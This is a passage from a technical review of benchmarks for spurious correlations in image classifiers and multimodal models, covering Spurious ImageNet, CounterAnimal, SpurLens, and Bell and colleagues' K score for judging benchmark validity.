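$$AUC_k = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big(p_k(x_i) > p_k(z_j)\big)$$

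The x_i are m ImageNet test photographs of class k, the z_j are n photographs of the cue alone, and p_k is the predicted probability of class k. Ties count as half.

Suppose a classifier gives "hummingbird" probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40 on three photographs of hummingbirds, and 0.60 and 0.10 on two photographs of empty feeders. Pairing each hummingbird photograph with each feeder photograph gives six pairs. The hummingbird photograph has the higher probability in all but one (0.40 against 0.60), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random probabilities would give 0.5 on average.

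AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks the images, so a high AUC doesn't guarantee correct labels. A classifier that gave every hummingbird photo a hummingbird probability of 0.99 and every feeder photo 0.90 would have an AUC of 1, although it would label every feeder "hummingbird".

The table gives the AUC averaged over the 100 classes. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. SpuFix is the team's correction.

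| Network | Training data | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Mean AUC | Mean AUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ImageNet | 57.4 | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8 | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1 | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1 | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0 | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0 | 0.917 | 0.925 |
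| ViT-L/14, CLIP | LAION-2B, then ImageNet | 88.2 | 0.912 | 0.914 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k cut ConvNeXt-L's share of wrongly ordered pairs from about 20% to 9%. One likely reason is that ImageNet-21k has separate classes for some of the cues, including bird feeders and flags, so the network learns to label them as such. The improvement was uneven, and the network still strongly associated flags with "flagpole".

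The network used to find the cues and rank the photographs scored lowest, at least partly because of that selection. But another adversarially trained ResNet-50, which was not used in the selection, scored only 0.651. Selection may also have lowered ConvNeXt-L's score, which is below ViT-B's here even though ConvNeXt-L is more accurate on ImageNet. A smaller ConvNeXt was one of the four classifiers used to choose which photographs to keep.

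SpuFix subtracts a cue's contribution whenever it is positive:

$$f_k^{SpuFix}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\, 0\}$$

S_k is the set of components that the researchers marked as spurious for class k. If the feeder component contributes 4 of a "hummingbird" output of 11, SpuFix subtracts it, leaving 7. If the component lowers the output, SpuFix changes nothing. To correct a different network, the researchers look for the direction in its features that varies most closely with α_l over the class's training images. Neither version requires retraining.

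SpuFix raised the first network's AUC by 0.133 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points. Some of the correct answers it lost had probably relied on spurious cues, since cropping often removes the object from photographs of balance beams and hockey pucks. The other networks in the table gained between 0.002 and 0.025 in AUC. The test somewhat favours SpuFix, which removes the same cues that the team used to select the photographs. The results don't show whether a network still relies on cues that nobody found.

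### Animals on easy and hard backgrounds

CounterAnimal keeps the object but changes its usual surroundings. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argued that earlier tests did not suit CLIP models because researchers had designed them around the weaknesses of networks trained on ImageNet.

To build CounterAnimal, researchers took animal names from ImageNet and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. They removed pictures that were unclear or showed the animal mostly hidden or too small. They then labelled each remaining photograph by hand with one of 14 backgrounds, such as snow, grass or sky.

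To choose the backgrounds, Wang's team used one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on 400 million captioned images from LAION. Without further training, the model matched each photograph with one of ImageNet's 1,000 class names in the phrase "A photo of …". The team kept an animal if the model's accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. Photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the easy group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the hard group. The resulting dataset contains 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

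The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees. Average accuracy over all the animals fell from 67.1% to 37.0%.

The project's web page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, calls the two groups "common" and "counter". The later names, "easy" and "hard", fit the selection rule better, since the team chose the groups by accuracy and not by how common each background was. The team separately counted backgrounds among the 100 LAION-5B images most relevant to each animal. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals in the table, the hard one for seven, and there was one tie. Many of the counts are very small, and for vultures the team compared grass with sky, not sky with trees. Still, the counts support the idea that CLIP models do better on backgrounds they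 have often seen with the animal.

Other CLIP models also did worse on the hard group. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the drop shrank from 24.2 points for the small ViT-B/32 to 10.6 for the much larger ViT-bigG/14. Drops were also smaller with carefully filtered training data, but more data alone did not reliably reduce them. For ViT-L/14, the drop was 9.4 points with the filtered DataComp collection and 16.0 with LAION-2B.

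### How one model's errors shape the comparison

Wang and colleagues found that ImageNet networks lost less accuracy on CounterAnimal than CLIP models did, and described the ImageNet networks as more robust to its spurious features. But they had used a CLIP model to choose the backgrounds. To see how much this mattered, they repeated the selection with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and called the new set CounterAnimal-I.

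| Drop from easy to hard (points) | CLIP model chose | ImageNet ResNet-50 chose |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (chose the first set) | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI's data | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 20.0 | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's data | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 (chose the second set) | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/32 | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 10.0 | 18.4 |
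| ImageNet ConvNeXt-L | 7.7 | 12.7 |

With the ViT-B/32 architecture, the ImageNet network loses eight fewer points than OpenAI's CLIP model in the first column and three more in the second. The ranking of the two families therefore depends on which one was used to choose the backgrounds. Wang's team read this as evidence that each family learns different cues, which is plausible, but neither version can show which family relies less on context in general. Spawrious has the same problem, because Lynch's team picked some splits on which ERM did badly.

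By contrast, *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP models more robust than linear classifiers on photographs of misleading cues, including 50 cues from Neuhaus's work. Those 50 cues came from an ImageNet network, so CLIP had an advantage on them that it lacked on CounterAnimal.

Selecting the best and worst backgrounds also exaggerates the drop, because part of the difference between them is due to chance. Suppose a model recognised an animal in 70% of photographs whatever the background, and there were 100 photographs for each of five backgrounds. The highest and lowest accuracies would still differ by about 11 points on average, so the 5% rule would usually keep the animal. Testing another model on the same photographs doesn't fully remove this effect, because a blurred photograph or an oddly posed animal may be difficult for every model. A better design would choose the backgrounds using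 half of the photographs and measure the drop on the other half.

The real drops are mostly too large for chance alone to explain, but some of the selected differences clearly did not carry over to other models. For one animal, the model used to choose the backgrounds was 17 points less accurate on the hard background, while a CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on the same data was nine points more accurate on it. Wording also affected the results. The first model's drop shrank from 30.2 to 23.5 points when Wang's team replaced their single phrase with an average over 80 phrases.

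How well photographs selected for one model's failures test other models depends on how much the models share weaknesses. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) ranked ImageNet photographs by the strength of their misleading cues and measured how much accuracy each of 89 models lost in each class without the usual cue. The average correlation between two models' losses was 0.69, so classes that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, but the overlap is far from complete.

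It is also unclear how much of the drop on CounterAnimal comes from the background. A vulture against the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, while one in a tree is perched and may be partly behind branches. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested this with OCCAM, a method that separates the object from its background before classification. For two strong CLIP models, the drops were about 10% and 6%, nearly the same as without the separation. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) measured the effect of hiding different image regions and attributes most of the drop to viewpoint, size and confusion between similar species. It proposes a benchmark, COVAR, that varies these factors separately.

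### SpurLens and multimodal language models

Wang's team also tested CounterAnimal on two multimodal language models, which answer questions about images in words. When the models chose among 20 names for each animal, MiniGPT4's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 39.7%, and LLaVA-1.5's from 40.1% to 30.1%. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 fell by more points on the same task, from 86.4% to 72.1%. Relative to starting accuracy, however, LLaVA-1.5 fell by 25%, while MiniGPT4 and CLIP each fell by 17%.

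Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues designed *SpurLens* for such models. For each object, GPT-4 proposes cues, and a filter removes those that are part of the object or hard to detect. OWLv2, a program that finds objects named in text, then scores each photograph by how confidently it detects the cue. The method compares the 50 highest-scoring photographs with the 50 lowest-scoring for ImageNet, and 100 of each for COCO. The model answers three differently worded yes-or-no questions about whether the object is in each photograph.

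The comparison gives two gaps:

$$\text{PA gap} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{object, cue}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{object, no cue})$$

$$\text{HR gap} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{no object, cue}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{no object, no cue})$$

Perception accuracy (PA) is the share of "yes" answers when the object is present, and hallucination rate (HR) is the share when it is absent. Llama-3.2, for instance, recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but only 83% of those in unusual places such as warehouses, a PA gap of 13 points. When no hydrant was present, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures.

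These are the averages over the 100 ImageNet classes in Spurious ImageNet, using the cue with the largest gap for each class:

| "Yes" answers (%) | Object, with cue | Object, without cue | No object, with cue | No object, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 98.4 | 91.7 | 12.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 97.0 | 83.3 | 18.8 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.2 | 90.6 | 72.9 | 9.0 | 0.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 93.0 | 77.3 | 18.4 | 1.0 |
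| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7 | 83.8 | 5.2 | 0.2 |

The PA gaps range from about 7 to 18 points, and the HR gaps from 5 to 17. According to the paper's text, hallucinations on ImageNet rise at least 18-fold for every model, but the rise for Qwen3.5 is only about tenfold. On COCO, the PA gaps range from 10.5 to 20.4 points and the HR gaps from 6.5 to 19.2.

Qwen3.5, from February 2026, is the newest model in the comparison. Its gaps are wider than the older Qwen2-VL's on ImageNet but narrower on COCO, so the two versions show no clear trend. Hosseini's team tested only a small version with nine billion parameters, and its results may not apply to larger models. They also warn against using their figures to compare models directly, because the method looks for a strong cue for each model, not necessarily the strongest one.

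Taking the largest of many gaps also biases the averages upward somewhat, as choosing extreme backgrounds does in CounterAnimal. The team reports that the gaps exceed those from a random baseline, and people agreed with the detector about the cue in 93% of a sample from COCO and 90% of a sample from ImageNet. The cues therefore seem to matter, but the averages are for the worst cue found for each object rather than a typical one.

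Some of the reliance probably comes from the part of the model that processes the image. When Hosseini's team trained simple classifiers on features from that part alone, the average PA gap on Hard ImageNet was about six points, close to Qwen2-VL's 5.9.

### Cues without objects and objects without cues

Spurious ImageNet and the HR gap test whether a cue alone triggers a prediction, while CounterAnimal and the PA gap test whether a model can recognise an object without its usual context. A model can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a network predicts "hummingbird" when its evidence score exceeds 3. If the bird adds 5 and a feeder adds 4, the network recognises hummingbirds without a feeder, but it also predicts "hummingbird" for an empty feeder. If each adds 2, an empty feeder doesn't trigger the prediction, but the network misses hummingbirds when there is no feeder.

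The two kinds of test also have different weaknesses. When the cue appears alone, an unusual pose or a small object can't explain the error. But an ImageNet classifier must choose one of 1,000 classes, and a photograph of an empty bird feeder may have no correct label among them. "Hummingbird" is then perhaps no worse than any other answer. A bee on a feeder is a fairer test, since "bee" is one of the classes, and the classifiers in *Spurious Features Everywhere* labelled some such photographs "hummingbird" as well. Researchers must also be sure that the object is absent. *SpurLens* left three COCO classes, including keyboards, out of its hallucination results because annotators had often failed to label them.

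How often models err on these photographs depends heavily on the answer format. Every photograph in Spurious ImageNet fooled at least two of the four classifiers used to select it. When Hosseini's team asked three multimodal models whether the object was there, the models answered "yes" for only 9.5% to 12.5% of the photographs with cues. These models could answer "no", and their errors had not been used to select the photographs.

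Experiments with different instructions show why it helps to run both tests. Hosseini's team measured recognition on Hard ImageNet and hallucination on Spurious ImageNet:

| LLaVA-1.6, "yes" answers (%) | Object, without cue | No object, with cue |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 85.2 | 12.5 |
| Told to focus on details and avoid misleading backgrounds | 91.2 | 24.6 |
| Asked to describe the image first | 72.0 | 5.6 |

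Telling LLaVA to avoid misleading backgrounds helped it recognise more objects without their usual cues, but also nearly doubled its hallucinations. Asking it for a description first reduced hallucinations, but it then recognised fewer of these objects. The simplest explanation is that the instructions changed how readily the model said "yes" rather than how much it relied on context. With only one of the two tests, one of these instructions would have looked like a remedy.

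## Whether the context is what makes a benchmark hard

ERM's worst-group accuracy on SubpopBench's NICO++ is about half what it is on Waterbirds, but NICO++ also has 60 categories instead of two, and some of its groups have no training images. To measure how much of the difficulty comes from context, researchers need to compare the same task with and without the misleading link. They can do this in Waterbirds by pasting the birds onto other backgrounds, but for ordinary photographs Bell and colleagues changed the training instead.

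### Three requirements

In SubpopBench's published scores, DFR is the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++. Starting from this disagreement, Bell's team proposed three requirements for a benchmark that compares such methods.

"ERM failure" means that ordinary training does clearly worse on some groups than on others. This requirement is partly a response to *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced DomainBed and found that carefully implemented ERM matched the best specialised methods on its datasets. "Discriminative power" means that different methods get different worst-group accuracies. "Convergent validity" means that two benchmarks rank methods alike if spurious correlation contributes similarly to their difficulty, and disagree more the more its contribution differs between them.

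The team measured ERM failure by the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups, and discriminative power by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods. They set no numerical cut-offs. ImageNetBG fails on discriminative power with 2.16 points, while Animals vs. Plants, a control dataset the team made, passes with 2.96.

Low discriminative power can also mean that all the tested methods fail equally. Bell's team mention this possibility but doubt that it matters in practice. Results on Spurious Vehicles, the generated set of cars, suggest that it can matter. All four standard methods tested on it scored below 10% on the worst group, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, even though the context caused most of the errors.

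### How K works

Convergent validity requires a measure of how much difficulty the correlation causes. Bell and colleagues argue that this depends on how often label and attribute occur together, how easily the network learns the attribute, and how hard the intended task is. Their score, K, compares two networks of the same design on the worst test group:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{test}^{WG} \mid X_{test}^{WG}, M_{RW})}{P(Y_{test}^{WG} \mid X_{test}^{WG}, M_{ERM})}$$

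X are the images in that group and Y are their correct labels. M_ERM is a network trained in the ordinary way. M_RW is a network trained with each image weighted by the size of the training set divided by the size of the image's group. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land gets a weight of 4,795/56, or about 86, and a landbird on land gets 4,795/3,498, or about 1.4. All four groups then have the same total weight, so the background no longer helps predict the label.

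Suppose the worst group has three photographs of waterbirds on land. The ERM network gives "waterbird" probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.01. The reweighted network gives 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.2. The ratio is 20, so K is 3.0 with natural logarithms and 1.3 with base 10. Averaged over the three images, K is 1.0 with natural logarithms and 0.43 with base 10.

The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm or whether K is an average. K is almost certainly an average per image. For Waterbirds, K is 1.32 and the worst group has 642 test images. If 1.32 were the total over those images, the two networks would give almost identical probabilities, which is hard to reconcile with the large difference in their accuracy. Natural logarithms seem more likely than base 10, since the usual training loss uses them. If so, the reweighted network gives the correct label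 3.7 times the probability that ERM does on a typical image from the worst Waterbirds group. With base 10, the factor would be 21.

K also depends on how confident the networks are, not just how often they are right. In a two-class task, ERM is wrong whether it gives the correct label a probability of 0.4 or 0.01. If the reweighted network gives that label a probability of 0.6, the first case contributes 0.4 to the total before averaging and the second contributes 4.1.

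### Altered Waterbirds images

To check that K behaves sensibly, Bell's team altered Waterbirds in several ways. K rose as they strengthened the link between bird and background. It fell when they added random colour noise to the backgrounds or replaced them with plain grey, except in a version where bird and background were uncorrelated. Noise on the birds raised K because it made the background more useful by comparison. Mutual information, a common measure of how strongly two variables are associated, stays the same under either kind of noise because it doesn't depend on the pixels.

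The team also built two new datasets with the same group sizes as Waterbirds. Citybirds pastes birds onto urban and rural scenes, and its K is also 1.32. Animals vs. Plants, which has a K of 0.22, uses photographs from Asia and Europe, with the continent as the spurious attribute. A simple classifier could not identify the continent better than chance, so this correlation should be of little use to a network.

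Replacing the reweighted network with one trained by GroupDRO gave almost the same values, with a correlation of 0.97. This is weaker support than it may seem. Both methods use the same group labels and put more weight on groups where ERM tends to fail, so something that stops one from helping will often stop the other.

These checks give good reason to trust K when comparing two versions of one dataset. They give less reason to trust it when comparing a two-class dataset with a 60-class one, because the networks, groups and task difficulty all differ.

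### The values

| | K | Spread of ERM accuracy across groups (points) | Best worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 87.8 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 87.0 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 91.8 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 80.0 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 78.2 |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.1 | 37.8 |

MetaShift, ImageNetBG and NICO++ all have a much lower K than Waterbirds. By this measure, these newer benchmarks depend less on the spurious correlation, even though the best method on NICO++ reaches only 37.8% worst-group accuracy. MetaShift's K is even slightly below that of Animals vs. Plants, which has almost no usable cue.

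CelebA has the highest K, but Bell's team say nobody should use it for benchmarking, because its binary gender labels reinforce harmful views. Researchers still use it, however. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports results on CelebA, Waterbirds and MetaShift, and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) includes CelebA and Waterbirds among its five datasets.

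### Unequal classes

Weighting every group equally removes the link between context and label, but it also balances the classes, so K can be high for a dataset with no meaningful spurious correlation. Yang and colleagues provide numbers to check this, including Cramér's V, which measures how strongly label and attribute are associated in the training data, from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). In CheXpert, a network must classify chest X-rays by whether they show a medical finding, and the attributes are the patient's race and gender.

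| | K | Cramér's V | ERM (%) | Reweighted by class (%) | Reweighted by group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 0.87 | 69.1 | 71.9 | 86.9 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 0.31 | 57.6 | 69.6 | 89.7 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 0.03 | 41.7 | 73.7 | 75.7 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 0.41 | 82.1 | 83.1 | 85.6 |

The last three columns show worst-group accuracy. They slightly flatter group reweighting, because Yang's team used test data to select those models.

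CheXpert has about the same K as Waterbirds, although race and gender are almost unrelated to its label. About 90% of its training images belong to one class, and balancing the classes accounts for 32 of the 34 points that group reweighting gains. Its K therefore seems to reflect class imbalance rather than a spurious correlation. In CelebA, class reweighting accounts for over a third of the gain from group reweighting.

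The problem is much smaller for Waterbirds, where class reweighting gains only 2.8 of the 17.8 points. Animals vs. Plants has the same unequal classes but a K of only 0.22, though it may be an easier task. So most of Waterbirds' K of 1.32 probably comes from the background. A cleaner version of K would compare group reweighting with class reweighting rather than with ERM.

### When reweighting cannot help

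A low K is also ambiguous, because it may mean only that reweighting was the wrong remedy. Yang's team found that balancing the data when training the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlation and by 11.9 on those dominated by unequal classes. It lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on datasets where some combinations of label and attribute were missing from training.

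The groups in ImageNetBG are nine classes of equal size, so reweighting them is identical to ERM and K has to be about zero. That value is therefore not evidence that the background is unimportant.

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG fails all three requirements, partly because ERM's accuracy has a standard deviation of only 0.65 points across its groups. This figure looks too low. In Yang's full results, ERM averages 88.4% on ImageNetBG and 81.0% on the worst class. If one of nine classes is 7.4 points below the average, the standard deviation must be at least 2.6 points. The 0.65 could be consistent with Yang's results if a different class did worst in each run and the differences largely cancelled out, but that seems unlikely. ImageNetBG may still have the smallest spread of these benchmarks, and the methods tested on it do score alike.

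The value for NICO++ is doubtful for other reasons. Reweighting can't help a group with no training images, and it gives very large weights to groups with only a few. The worst test group probably contains a dozen images or fewer, so one confident mistake could change K considerably. Bell's team also left NICO++ out of their batch-size test because training became unstable. In Yang's experiments, group reweighting raised worst-group accuracy on NICO++ from 37.6% to 41.9%, whereas a negative K means the reweighted network gave the correct labels lower probabilities.

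Only MetaShift's low K is therefore reasonably informative, and it agrees with the small gain from reweighting by group. It may still be too low, because MetaShift's indoor and outdoor labels come from incomplete tags, and K became worse at detecting the correlation in Waterbirds when Bell's team assigned some images to the wrong background group.

Bell's comparison doesn't include Spawrious or the annotated ImageNet sets. In the many-to-many version of Spawrious, each breed appears equally often on its two training backgrounds, so all the training groups are the same size. Reweighting would again change nothing, and K would be about zero. The same is true of Spurious Vehicles, although its scenes cause most of the errors. K works only for correlations that have some exceptions in the training data.

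### Labels and base models

K covers only labelled attributes. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* argues that the group labels in standard benchmarks don't capture all the spurious correlations in them. For example, if dogs in a photograph collection usually wear collars, a network might learn to use the collar, and balancing indoor and outdoor photographs would not remove that cue. The annotated ImageNet sets would need group labels before anyone could calculate K for them.

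K depends on the network as well as the dataset. Bell's team used a ResNet-50 for images and found that other learning rates and batch sizes gave similar values, but a different pretrained network could change K much more. In Yang's experiments on Waterbirds, a vision transformer (ViT-B) pretrained with CLIP on LAION-2B reached 39.6% worst-group accuracy with ERM and 75.5% with DFR. The same architecture pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram photographs reached 82.7% and 87.5%. Balanced data therefore helped the first network by about 36 points and the second by only about five. Waterbirds would probably have a much lower K with the second network.

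### Agreement between benchmarks

Bell and colleagues tested convergent validity by correlating the methods' worst-group accuracies on one benchmark with those on another. They then measured how fast this correlation fell as the difference in K grew. It fell by 0.41 per point of difference for Waterbirds and Citybirds, 0.34 for CelebA, 0.15 for MetaShift and 0.03 for ImageNetBG.

Some of this pattern is expected from how K works. Reweighting improves on ERM by a similar amount on benchmarks with a similar K, and the comparison includes both methods. Several other methods also give rare groups more weight, so their scores will tend to move in the same direction. Citybirds strengthens the pattern for Waterbirds because it is nearly the same benchmark with different scenery.

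Each slope also depends on only a few other benchmarks. The slopes for the two text datasets are especially questionable. Each text dataset can be compared with only one other text dataset, so its slope also needs image benchmarks, and Bell's team say that K values from image and language networks aren't comparable.

Even real agreement between benchmarks would be limited evidence that they are valid. Two benchmarks could rank methods alike because both have unequal classes, or because both reward the same way of selecting models. Agreement with performance in actual use would be more convincing, but no such results are available for these benchmarks.

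### Choosing a method from the closest benchmark

Bell's team suggest that people with a new dataset calculate its K, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that did best on that benchmark. They tested this advice by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new one. They compared the chosen methods with GroupDRO, which did best on average over all benchmarks, and resampling, which did best on average over the benchmarks they judged valid. CMNIST is a set of coloured handwritten digits, and Dollar Street shows household objects from different world regions.

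| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Closest benchmark | GroupDRO | Resampling | Best method on closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CheXpert | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.4 |
| CheXpert | Citybirds | 71.8 | 74.2 | 74.0 |
| Citybirds | Waterbirds | 89.5 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| CMNIST | Waterbirds | 70.8 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| MetaShift | CMNIST | 75.9 | 80.0 | 72.3 |
| NICO++ | MetaShift | 33.3 | 35.6 | 35.6 |
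| Waterbirds | Citybirds | 84.8 | 85.6 | 86.7 |
| Dollar Street | NICO++ | 58.7 | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| Average | | 71.5 | 72.3 | 71.8 |

The paper counts five successes out of eight, including a tie on NICO++, where the advice selects resampling anyway. Three of the four outright wins are by less than half a point. In Yang's experiments, the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 points for each of the two leading choices on CelebA, so the 0.2-point win there could easily be chance. The largest win, 1.1 points on Waterbirds, relies on Citybirds, a near copy of Waterbirds, and few people with a new dataset will have a near copy of it.

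On average, always resampling does slightly better than following the advice. This result depends on MetaShift, where the advice is to use LISA, which scores 7.7 points below resampling. That gap is large in percentage terms but may be only five images per run, because the MetaShift scores are consistent with a worst group of 65 images.

MetaShift also shows that the closest eligible benchmark may still have a very different K. MetaShift has a K of 0.18, and its closest match, CMNIST, has a K of 0.80. Animals vs. Plants is much closer, but Bell's team had excluded it for low convergent validity. GroupDRO, the best method on Animals vs. Plants, would have scored 75.9% on MetaShift, better than LISA but below resampling.

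The advice also has limited practical use, because calculating K requires group labels and training two networks. Anyone with those labels can set aside some of the data and compare a few methods directly. Bell also found that CRT, reweighting, resampling and GroupDRO all combined high typical accuracy with fairly small variation between benchmarks, which may be more useful for choosing which methods to compare.

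### Accuracy on the line

Another way to check a benchmark's validity is to compare many networks on familiar and unfamiliar data. When the networks that do better on familiar data also do better on unfamiliar data, researchers call the pattern "accuracy on the line". A harmful spurious correlation should disrupt this pattern, because relying more on the background raises a network's accuracy where the correlation holds and lowers it where it doesn't.

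Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, worked out the conditions under which a change in the data reveals reliance on spurious features, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. They audited leading benchmarks, found that most still show accuracy on the line, and concluded that these are probably unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations. This agrees with Bell's broader point that a benchmark can be hard without testing what its users think it tests.

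The pattern can also result from pooling different kinds of test images. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a search method called OODSelect to find coherent subsets of test images where accuracy on the line does not hold. A benchmark can therefore look free of harmful correlations on average and still contain many images on which the networks with the best ordinary accuracy do worse. Such a search will find some subsets by chance, so the strongest evidence would come from networks that were not used to select them.
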